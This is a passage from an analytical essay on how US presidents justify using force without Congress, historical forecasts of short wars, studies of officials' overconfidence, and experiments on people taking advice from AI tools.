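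As Waxman recounts, Justice Department lawyers reasoned that Congress had approved the operation by paying for it. The War Powers Resolution rules out that inference unless the funding law expressly authorises the fighting. Members of Congress sued, and an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. The matter was left unsettled mainly because of politics. Clinton could not win a majority in the House, and the House did not want responsibility for either continuing or stopping the fighting. The expectation of a short campaign made it easier for both to avoid a decision.

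The 2011 intervention in Libya began as a response to a real emergency, with Muammar Gaddafi's forces closing on Benghazi. The Security Council authorised force on 17 March, and American strikes began two days later. President Obama told congressional leaders to expect heavy American involvement for days rather than weeks. NATO's operation lasted until the end of October, and he never obtained a vote in favour of it. In June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but on the same day it voted 238 to 180 against cutting off most of the money. The need for haste explains the lack of a vote for the first few weeks at most. After that, Obama would probably have lost a vote, and members who disliked the operation did not want the blame for ending it.

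### Syria in 2013

Legislatures did restrain leaders over Syria two years later. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States and Britain prepared to punish the Syrian government with air strikes. David Cameron lost his vote in the Commons on 29 August and dropped the plan. Two days later Obama said he would ask Congress to authorize a strike, though he maintained that he could order one alone.

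The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution by 10 votes to 7 on 4 September. The resolution allowed 60 days of action, with one 30-day extension, and barred ground troops from combat. Neither chamber voted on it. News organisations' counts suggested that the House would refuse authorisation, and on 10 September Obama asked for a delay to pursue a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

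Secretary of State John Kerry had promised an "unbelievably small" effort, so predicting a small operation does not always persuade a legislature. The delay also mattered. In the ten days after Obama's announcement, members of Congress heard from constituents who opposed a strike, and diplomats worked out an alternative that had not been available in August.

Still, Obama was reluctant to attack and chose to ask Congress, and a more determined president might not have. President Trump bombed Syria over chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018 without asking Congress. Obama's threat of a strike may also have helped produce the Russian offer.

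### The nature, scope and duration test

When a president uses force without a vote in Congress, the Office of Legal Counsel usually explains why he may. Its lawyers accept that only Congress can declare war. They infer that the president may order anything smaller than a war, and then judge whether the planned operation is small enough. In *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, the law professor Rebecca Ingber (2024) traces the idea through internal memos back to 1965. The test took its present form in a 1994 opinion on Haiti by Walter Dellinger, then head of the office.

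Clinton had been ready to invade Haiti to restore its elected president. The generals who had seized power gave way at the last moment, and about 20,000 American troops landed almost unopposed. The Office of Legal Counsel looked at the "nature, scope, and duration of the anticipated deployment" and concluded that it was not a war in the constitutional sense. Its lawyers relied on the consent of Haiti's legitimate government and also saw no risk of "major or prolonged hostilities or serious casualties" on either side. Ingber adds that they took care to note that there had been no preparatory bombardment.

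An extract in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism* shows that the president, "together with his military and intelligence advisors", determined that the deployment would fall short of war. The lawyers relied on that forecast. The forecast could be vague. New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security, which catalogues presidents' reports to Congress, codes the expected length of the Haiti mission as "mission-bound but indeterminate".

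Later opinions kept the test but dropped many of the conditions. Justice Department lawyers applied it to peacekeepers in Bosnia in 1995, in *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia*, where they worried that ground troops are hard to withdraw once fighting starts. In 2011 they approved heavy bombing of Libya without an invasion force. They wrote that only "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically with significant danger to US personnel over a substantial period, would count as war.

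In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel approved air strikes on three Syrian chemical-weapons sites without the consent of Syria's government or a Security Council resolution. Its opinion, *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), rests on the judgement that the "anticipated hostilities" would stay below the level of war. The opinion is dated 31 May, nearly seven weeks after the president ordered the strikes. The lawyers may well have given the same advice orally beforehand, but they wrote the opinion after the outcome was known.

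Ingber gives two reasons for the drift. First, no single factor was essential, so each new opinion could omit one or two that the last had relied on. Second, lawyers seldom write down a refusal, because a president who is told "no" usually drops the plan and no longer needs a memo. Later lawyers therefore find mostly approvals to reason from. She describes the result as a bar that, for the lawyers, always seems "just a little higher than the operation they seek to justify".

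The second part of the test, whether the operation serves an important national interest, constrains presidents even less. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, explains that the lawyers ask only whether the president could reasonably think it does. He also finds that they now judge the size of an operation mainly by the danger to American personnel. In earlier opinions, lawyers also considered whether the action was defensive, among other things.

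Nobody can observe any of this in advance, so lawyers apply the test to what officials expect. The shorter and safer an operation looks, the less the president needs Congress. If the forecast turns out wrong, only the 60-day limit, not the test, requires him to go to Congress for a vote.

### One operation, two forecasts

Suppose a president wants to use aircraft and a few dozen commandos to destroy missile batteries that a hostile state has placed along a shipping strait. Planners think the enemy will either absorb the attack or retaliate against American bases in the region. The fighting will last 5 days and kill 3 Americans if the enemy absorbs the attack, or last 120 days and kill 400 if it retaliates. The chance of retaliation is 5% under one set of assumptions about the enemy's leaders and 30% under another. All these figures are invented.

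| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation | 5% | 30% |
| Most likely length | 5 days | 5 days |
| Most likely US deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Average length | 11 days | 40 days |
| Average US deaths | 23 | 122 |

The averages weight each outcome by its probability. Under forecast A, for example, the average length is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 120, or about 11 days.

The aircraft, commandos and targets are the same under both forecasts. Under forecast A, a lawyer can comfortably write that nobody anticipates a prolonged engagement. Forecast B gives a 30 percent chance of a war twice as long as the 60-day limit. In that case, a lawyer who took seriously the Haiti opinion's attention to the risk of major or prolonged hostilities ought to advise the president to seek approval from Congress.

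The most likely outcome is also the same, so an official who tells the lawyers only what will probably happen can hide the difference without saying anything false.

AI could make forecast A easier to obtain, because staff can rerun a model with softer assumptions until it returns 5% instead of 30%. But lawyers could also insist on seeing every run, including the ones the planners disliked, which few staffs could have supplied by hand.

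### The opinion on capturing Maduro

On the night of 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had addressed an opinion on the plan to the National Security Council's legal adviser on 23 December. The opinion was 22 pages long (WTOP, *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power*, 2026). The Justice Department released a heavily redacted version on 13 January (Pompilio, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, 2026). The lawyers relied on "how the facts were briefed to us on December 22" (quoted by KEYT) and signed the opinion the next day, though they may have started drafting it earlier.

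Ingber examined the opinion in Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*. The lawyers acknowledged that "boots on the ground" were the kind of force most likely to need approval by Congress. They expected "significant resistance", with as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route, and they called regime change an "inevitable" result. The plan also included a preparatory bombardment. Ingber points out that the Haiti opinion had approved sending troops and the Libya opinion had approved a bombardment, and that in each case the lawyers had counted the absence of the other element as a reason for calling the operation less than war. The Venezuelan plan had both elements, but the lawyers relied on the two earlier approvals without applying their limits.

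They also wrote that even "the full loss of the strike force", which included Delta Force soldiers and more than 150 aircraft, was unlikely to amount to the sustained casualties of a war in the constitutional sense. For comparison, they cited 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam. That is roughly the number killed in action; more than 58,000 Americans died in the war, and many more were wounded. A war can need approval long before its casualties reach that level, and Ingber calls the comparison odd because Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in reaction to the losses in Vietnam.

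The 400 deaths in the invented long war are about 1% of 40,934. By that comparison, forecast B would pass almost as easily as forecast A, and AI could not plausibly improve or distort a forecast enough to change the legal answer. Forecasts matter to this check only while lawyers keep the threshold low enough for a realistic operation to cross it.

The lawyers said the hardest part of their analysis was whether the raid would lead to a larger war, either because many Americans died or because Venezuela fell into disorder. They did not estimate how likely that was. According to their analysis, quoted in Newsday, officials had assured them that there was "no contingency plan to engage in any substantial and sustained operation" if US troops died in large numbers, and no contingency plan to occupy the country if there was unrest. Because nobody currently planned a war, the lawyers concluded that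 the operation was not one.

This reasoning has some merit. A president who orders a raid intends something different from one who orders an occupation, and if unrest later seemed to require an occupation, he could ask Congress then. But that may be too late, for a reason given in the office's own earlier opinions. Once troops are on the ground and in danger, Congress may no longer have a real choice. The absence of a plan also doesn't make escalation less likely, and may make it more likely, because commanders would have to improvise.

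The reasoning also gives officials a reason not to prepare. In the 2018 Syria opinion, the lawyers treated measures to limit casualties and avoid escalation as points in the operation's favour. Under the Maduro opinion, a careful plan for what might go wrong is evidence that the president needs Congress. Ingber calls this the "not war by virtue of not planning" theory. The raid achieved its immediate aim within hours, but that does not show that the risk beforehand was small. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* applies similar factors to the same operation and reaches the opposite conclusion to the Maduro opinion, citing the expected American casualties, the known risk of escalation and the aim of removing a head of state.

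Fast AI planning could make the lawyers' assurance harder to give. A language model can outline within minutes what to do if thirty soldiers die or if crowds take over the capital, and a diligent staff officer would probably ask it to. Officials would then have to disclose a contingency plan or explain why it did not count. They could say that a machine's draft is not a plan until a commander adopts it. They could also tell the staff not to ask, but then the staff would lack the tool's warnings where they were most useful. A lawyer could address this by asking what the staff thought would happen after heavy losses, whether or not anyone had called the answer a plan.

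In their accounts of the opinion, neither Ingber nor Anderson links AI to the forecasts the lawyers used. In the quoted passages, the lawyers attribute the facts and assurances to officials who gave briefings. But officials can brief lawyers without saying what software produced a number, and much of the text is redacted.

### Fighting without "hostilities"

Once an operation has begun, the 60-day limit applies only if US forces are in "hostilities". Government lawyers have interpreted that word narrowly too, by focusing on the danger to Americans.

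The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out for Libya on 20 May 2011, while American aircraft and drones were still striking targets. The New York Times reported the following month that the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, had told Obama that the operation amounted to hostilities. He preferred the advice of the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, and the White House counsel, Robert Bauer, who thought it did not. The internal check produced objections from two senior lawyers, but it did not stop the president from relying on others.

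Koh defended the position before a Senate committee that June. He argued that the mission, the exposure of US troops, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. American forces had suffered no casualties from enemy fire, and no American troops were on the ground. He could fairly add that Congress had never defined "hostilities." But the House committee that drafted the law in 1973 had explained that it chose that word over "armed conflict" because it considered "hostilities" somewhat broader.

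In September 2025 the Trump administration began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs from Latin America. According to the legal website Lawfare, the Justice Department resisted publishing its legal opinion on the strikes. Two people told The Intercept (2025) that the opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets on the ground that the United States is in armed conflict with the cartels and the drugs earn them money.

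As the 60-day limit approached in early November, The Washington Post reported that Gaiser had told lawmakers it did not apply. The administration reasoned that the strikes came mostly from drones, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to harm any American. The strikes had by then killed more than 60 people. On these accounts, the government claimed to be in an armed conflict, which gave it permission to kill, but not in hostilities, which would have required permission from Congress. The 1973 committee had thought hostilities was a wider category than armed conflict. *On the Gaiser Nomination* (Fidell and Lepper, 2026) identifies Gaiser as the administration's chief source of legal advice justifying both the boat strikes and the war with Iran, and opposes his appointment as a judge.

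The rationale for the narrow reading is that Congress passed the law after a war that killed tens of thousands of Americans, and a strike that nobody can retaliate against is unlikely to trap US troops in another. Anderson replies that the framers gave Congress the power to declare war to check presidents' foreign adventures as well as to save soldiers' lives. On the narrow reading, Congress has less say over the use of force as weapons keep Americans further from danger. Even an accurate planning tool could contribute to this. If it correctly predicted that no American would die, the lawyers could use the prediction to leave Congress out of a campaign that killed many other people.

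### Whether politics or law still restrains presidents

Waxman thinks this legal history makes presidents look freer than they are. He observes that since Korea the United States has not fought a major ground war without formal authorisation from Congress. Lawyers study the wars that took place, which leaves out the ones presidents avoided because they expected opposition. He cites political scientists who found that presidents act militarily less often, and with less force, when they face resistance in Congress, especially when the other party controls it. Congress also acts after the fighting starts, and it helped pressure Ronald Reagan to withdraw from Lebanon and Clinton to withdraw from Somalia.

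Waxman doubts that requiring Congress to vote would produce better decisions. Congress approved the War of 1812, Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A president who has won a vote shares the blame with Congress for whatever follows, and so may be more willing to escalate than one who acted alone.

In a companion essay written in reply, Ingber agrees that Congress can influence how a war goes. But she thinks the decision to begin a war and the period before it matter most, because members can hardly refuse to support troops already in danger. She also doubts that new statutes would be enough, since executive-branch lawyers tend to interpret limits as permissions, as they did with the 60-day clock. Presidents also delegate the power to use force to officials and commanders whose choices Congress and the public may never see.

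In 2013, Obama was restrained from striking Syria in the way Waxman describes, even though he thought he had the legal authority to act. Libya is closer to Ingber's account, because the House would neither approve the operation nor stop it. Part of the disagreement is about the size of the operation. Waxman's best evidence concerns big ground wars, and he accepts that drone strikes and cyber attacks get less scrutiny. Forecasts matter most for operations between these in size, the air campaigns and raids that are expected to end quickly.

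Political restraint also depends on a forecast of how long the fighting will last. A president who expects four months of it, rather than five days, also expects hearings, funerals and trouble at the next election. An over-optimistic estimate from an AI tool could therefore weaken both the political and the legal check. The research Waxman cites gives no reason to think that anticipated opposition would restrain a leader who does not expect a long war.

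Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, writes in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that "there are only political constraints" on presidents' use of force. He knows of no case in which the nature, scope and duration test stopped a president. If it ever seemed likely to, lawyers could rely on other opinions, including one on Iraq that was never withdrawn and would let a president attack to destroy dangerous weapons or change a regime. He holds Congress equally responsible, because it pays for an enormous military and rarely limits its use. After the smaller American strike on Iran in June 2025, he had called the constitutional law of war powers "inscrutable" in Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*.

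Anderson disagrees. He argues that the law makes some operations easier for a president than others, even when no court enforces it. The June 2025 strike was limited, fitted past practice and caused relatively little controversy at home or abroad. The much larger campaign of 2026 was hard to justify even under the executive branch's own legal theories, and he expected it to leave the president more isolated. He also thought that fighting past the 60-day limit would raise the risk of a lawsuit that judges felt obliged to decide, which gives a president some reason to stop or seek approval.

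Goldsmith's observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if lawyers rarely write down their refusals, as Ingber says, the files would contain only approvals even if the test had stopped several wars. He might have heard of unwritten refusals during his own time in the office, but not necessarily of those during other people's time there. Anderson's comparison also has a weakness, because a small strike would probably cause less controversy than a large one regardless of the law. Drafts showing that officials shrank or dropped a plan after their lawyers objected would help settle the question, but governments seldom release them.

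The answer affects how much harm AI could do through legal advice. If Goldsmith is right, an overly optimistic forecast changes only the wording of an opinion the lawyers would have written anyway, and the harm comes from convincing the president that the war will be short, with few losses. If Anderson is right, the estimate of length and losses can also determine whether the president goes to Congress at all, so it matters who checks that estimate before the lawyers rely on it.

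## Forecasts of quick wars: the historical record and tests of human judgment

Judging whether AI makes leaders too optimistic about a war requires knowing how optimistic leaders have been without AI. The best-known errors are forecasts of quick victories that never came, but planners have sometimes been far too pessimistic as well.

### Four forecasts

In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff, drafted a plan to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation and then turn on Russia. He was convinced France would fall within weeks. Many officials in the Prussian War Ministry also thought a war between armies of millions had to be short (Stein 2021, *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*). Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the basic plan but came to expect a long war, as did the military writers Colmar von der Goltz and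 Wilhelm von Blume. Moltke wanted to build up long-term stocks, but the War Ministry blocked him. The war that began in 1914 lasted more than four years.

*Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) reviews recent scholarship on 1914 and finds no consensus among military or political leaders on any side that the war would be short. People often cite such a belief as the reason leaders chose war. In the first weeks of the war, for example, the British Admiralty ordered warships that could not enter service before mid-1915. German planners gambled on a quick victory because they expected to lose a long war, so a better forecasting tool would have added little to what Moltke already believed.

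The American forecast for Iraq in 2003 was partly right. Six weeks before the invasion, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the war could last six days or six weeks, and that he doubted it would last six months. In slides from the previous August, planners assumed that only about 5,000 American troops would remain by the end of 2006. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that securing the country afterwards would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". Intelligence analysts had warned in January that Iraq's divided communities might fight one another once the regime fell.

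American planners had prepared the invasion of Iraq in detail, and Baghdad fell within three weeks. But American troops stayed until December 2011, and nearly 4,500 of them died. The political scientist Friedman (2025) writes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that senior officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and relied on an intuition that the army could easily stabilise the country.

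Russia's leaders expected to take Ukraine even faster. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, concluded in 2022 that Russia had planned to invade over ten days and be ready to annex the country by August. Very few people knew of the plan, and many units received their orders only hours before crossing the border. The people who objected publicly had no say in the decision. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel formerly of the Russian General Staff, wrote in a military weekly that Ukrainians would fight and that Russia would not win quickly. Russian troops retreated from around Kyiv within six weeks, and the war was still going on three years later.

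American officials made much the same mistake, so secrecy and wishful thinking in Moscow do not fully explain it. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Both governments could count Russian tanks but had no good measure of how hard Ukrainians would resist.

American planners greatly overestimated their casualties before the 1991 Gulf War. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) describes a December 1990 briefing at which military medical staff reportedly told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. In mid-February the army's personnel command was still forecasting 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. A Los Angeles Times review of the war's unrealised fears (1991) called the prediction of thousands of dead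 and wounded "almost universal". Jamieson's *The Victor* (2015) records that the war lasted from 17 January to 28 February and the ground campaign took four days. Fewer than 150 Americans died in action.

Two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe and General David Jones, had urged the Senate to give economic sanctions more time. The Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47. Other critics thought the casualty forecasts were too high. Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel, made his own forecasts using statistical methods based on past battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his scenarios, which included a 10-to-20-day frontal assault on the Iraqi forces in Kuwait. In a US Army study, *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Major Aaron Anderson found that Dupuy's forecasts were far more accurate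 than those of Third Army's planners, who overestimated both casualties and duration.

Part of the official error was probably deliberate caution, since medical planners would rather have empty beds than too few. Dupuy's success suggests that better forecasts may not always restrain leaders. In 1991 a better forecast was a more optimistic one. In the bargaining model, it would have lowered the expected losses from fighting and narrowed the range of settlements both sides would accept.

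### Why failed forecasts mislead

Three of these four wars are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often leaders are too optimistic. A fair sample would include more wars that went to plan, and also crises in which leaders read a gloomy forecast and kept the peace, though these leave few records.

Even a complete list of wars would exaggerate planners' bias toward optimism. Suppose there are 100 possible wars, each of which would last 100 days. Planners forecast 50 days for half of them and 150 days for the other half, so their forecasts are right on average. If leaders fight only when they expect a war to last less than 100 days, they will start the 50 wars with the low forecasts. Each of these will last twice as long as predicted, which will make the planners look far too optimistic.

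An AI tool that was right on average would look misleading for the same reason. Correcting for this would require scoring every forecast, including those for wars that never happened, and nobody can know how long those wars would have lasted. Researchers have therefore turned to games and to questions with answers they can check.

### Confidence under test

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had about 200 people play the leaders of rival countries in a simulated crisis. Before playing, each person predicted their rank among all 200, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Players who later launched unprovoked attacks had predicted 60th place on average, while players who avoided war had predicted 75th. The true ranks must average about 100, so even the players who avoided war overestimated themselves.

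In the experiment, players who were more confident of winning attacked more, but the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so it may not have caused the attacks. Aggressive people may both expect to win and enjoy attacking, in which case a more realistic forecast would not stop them. Men were also more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Losing a game also does the players little harm.

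Friedman studied people much closer to real decisions. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending military colleges in Canada, Italy, Norway and the United States. Almost three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official estimated, for 30 to 40 statements, the chance that the statement was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller set of questions required forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials made 63,130 judgements in all.

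They were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online did about as well. The forecasts were worse than the judgements about current facts, although Friedman cautions that the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

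He scored the officials by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time scores 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. The average score was 0.28, and 68% of the officials did worse than if they had always answered 50%. They had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

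The officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman gave some of them a statement, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and gave others its opposite. The average probabilities for such a pair should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. A planner who asks colleagues whether the enemy will collapse within a month may therefore get too high a probability, and so may one who asks whether the enemy will hold out. Overconfidence differs from optimism about war, since an overconfident official can also be too sure that an attack will fail or that the enemy is about to strike.

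Brief training improved officials' estimates. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took two minutes on average, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The trained group scored 0.274 and the others 0.291 (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from stating less certainty. Even the trained officials did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took the survey only once, so the effect may have worn off within days.

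These were quick answers to a survey, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition. Studies of finished intelligence work have more mixed results. He cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found the analysts underconfident. One explanation Friedman offers is that an organisation's procedures can correct, and even overcorrect, its members' overconfidence. If so, a leader who consults an AI model instead of the staff loses that correction, and an AI tool has to be more accurate than the agency's reviewed forecast as well as the leader's intuition.

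### What happened to unwelcome results

Sound analysis may not reach the senior officials who need it. In early 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's industry so that its leaders would rein in the guerrillas in the South. Harold Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes how a small group under Robert Johnson, another State Department official, studied the idea for about two weeks. The group concluded that the bombing would not work because North Vietnam's leaders cared more about uniting the country than about their factories, and would answer escalation with escalation. Officials restricted the report so tightly that Under Secretary of State George Ball, the administration's leading sceptic, received a copy only months later and through unofficial channels.

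The Joint Chiefs of Staff tested a similar strategy in a wargame called SIGMA I-64, from 6 to 9 April 1964. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 people each, drawn from the armed forces, civilian departments and intelligence agencies. Ford, then a CIA officer, took part. The American team bombed the North heavily, but the North kept up its pressure on the South. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, furiously claimed that the game was rigged. Higher-ranking officials played a second version in September and reached a similar result.

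LeMay's complaint had some basis, because umpires decided the outcome of each move by their own judgement. The game could show what informed people expected, but it could not prove that bombing would fail. But Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, examined the whole series from 1962 to 1967 and found the same warning in game after game, despite changes in players, scenarios and rules. According to them, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara objected that the games gave too much weight to emotion and too little to calculations of damage.

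Some players took the result seriously. Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why they were considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. Two CIA officers who had played in April wrote to their director that the assumptions behind the bombing were "highly dubious", but Ford knew of no reaction. It is unclear whether President Johnson saw the results. Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Robert Johnson believed the president probably had, while Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara's desk. Sustained bombing of the North began in early 1965.

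The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a U.S. military exercise, overrode a computer simulation. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an exercise that combined real and simulated forces and involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. It was meant to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly, against a fictional state on the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force. He concluded that the American side was about to attack and struck its fleet first with a coordinated wave of missiles.

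In the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise, a retired naval officer who assessed the damage judged that the blue fleet had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers recorded only four ships destroyed, none of those types. Van Riper, who led the red side, called the official figure "re-engineered" in his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The controllers had based it on the fewest ships the blue side needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to the red staff. Controllers told the red side which air-defence radars to switch on and later scripted the surrender of its troops on two islands. The blue side also fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have owned in the year the exercise depicted.

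The organisers restored the sunken fleet because thousands of real troops were waiting to carry out scheduled manoeuvres, and ending the exercise after the first naval battle would have wasted most of it. Doing so can be sensible if everyone treats the rest of the exercise as practice. Van Riper objected to treating it as a test, since after 29 July the blue commander no longer faced an enemy "who could win". Joint Forces Command nevertheless described the exercise as its most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts so far. But the command acknowledged in its own review that controllers had restricted the red side to ensure a blue victory, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

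Millennium Challenge tested a way of fighting, and Van Riper does not connect it in his report to the decision to invade Iraq the following March. It is relevant to decisions to go to war because it shows that people running a simulation can change an unwelcome result and still present the remaining results as evidence. Rerunning an AI model takes fewer people than resetting an exercise, so there would be fewer witnesses like Van Riper.

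### What extra days of debate can change

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case in which a few days of debate seem to have prevented a war. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he told his advisers that day that the United States would certainly "take out these missiles" with an air strike. Kennedy had time to think because the Soviets did not know that an American spy plane had photographed the sites. Over the next few days George Ball, the under secretary of state, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued for a naval blockade. On 21 October the air force general who would have led the strike told the president that he could not guarantee destroying every missile. Kennedy announced a blockade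 the next day, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October.

The extra days allowed a new option to gain support and exposed a weakness in the plan President Kennedy had first favoured. Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been different and much more dangerous. He was defending his brother's record, but recordings of the meetings confirm that the president changed his mind.

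Debate did not correct the most dangerous factual error. American intelligence estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were around 40,000, and it did not know that they had battlefield nuclear weapons. Better analysis, perhaps by software, might have done more to correct this than another week of meetings. The external check might also have pushed Kennedy towards war if he had needed Congress's consent on the evening of his speech. When he briefed congressional leaders shortly before it, Senators Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright argued for an invasion.

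Two and a half years later, Lyndon Johnson's administration deliberated for much longer and chose a disastrous war. Congress had passed the Tonkin Gulf resolution in days, but the executive branch spent well over a year debating whether to bomb the North and send large ground forces to the South. Ford counts about 12 intelligence estimates on Vietnam between June 1964 and June 1965, eight of them on how other countries would probably react to American moves. In October 1964 Ball wrote a 67-page critique, and McNamara was dismayed that he had put such doubts on paper.

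In July 1965 President Johnson heard the case for and against a much larger war in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed raising the number of American and allied battalions from 16 to 44, according to the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Under Secretary of State George Ball argued for cutting losses and negotiating. "No one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong," he told the president in *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam* (1965). Johnson chose to escalate. Ball stood alone among the president's advisers, according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007).

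Much of this deliberation came too late to matter. In March 1964 the administration adopted as official policy the belief that losing South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours. It asked the intelligence agencies about this only some ten weeks later. They answered that a rapid chain of collapses was unlikely, but by then planning was well advanced. Ford also thinks senior officials were weighing concerns that the analysts were not. The officials cared most about America's standing in the world, and Johnson did not want to look weak on communism in an election year. An accurate forecast of a long war would not by itself have answered those concerns.

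The sceptics also had less to offer than Kennedy's advisers had in 1962, when a blockade let Kennedy act without bombing. Robert Johnson's group could show that bombing North Vietnam would probably fail, but he admitted that it could not propose another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Officials who refused to accept that outcome felt they had no alternative, and having more time did not help them find one.

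## Experiments on people who take advice from AI

The officials in Friedman's surveys were overconfident without AI advice. To test whether such advice improves or worsens people's judgement, researchers can choose at random who receives it. In most of these experiments, participants did tasks very different from deciding on a war, such as identifying aircraft, forecasting share prices or discussing their opinions with a chatbot.

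### Advice about aircraft

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn showed pictures of military aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

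People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. More self-confident participants switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with just over 25% for those who got none right. Many political leaders probably have a little knowledge of AI and a lot of confidence in themselves, so it is hard to guess whether they would defer more or less than the participants did. Switching was not always a mistake, since about half of the AI's recommendations were correct.

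Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for skill at the task, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

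Both groups made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Distrust of software may explain some of these rejections, but the experiment could not separate it from participants' confidence in their first answers. Rejecting good advice can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

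Participants switched only slightly more often after advice from an AI than after advice from a human analyst. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the figures for the young, educated members of the public were 12.1% and 11.1%. On this evidence, much of what looks like automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from anyone. But cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

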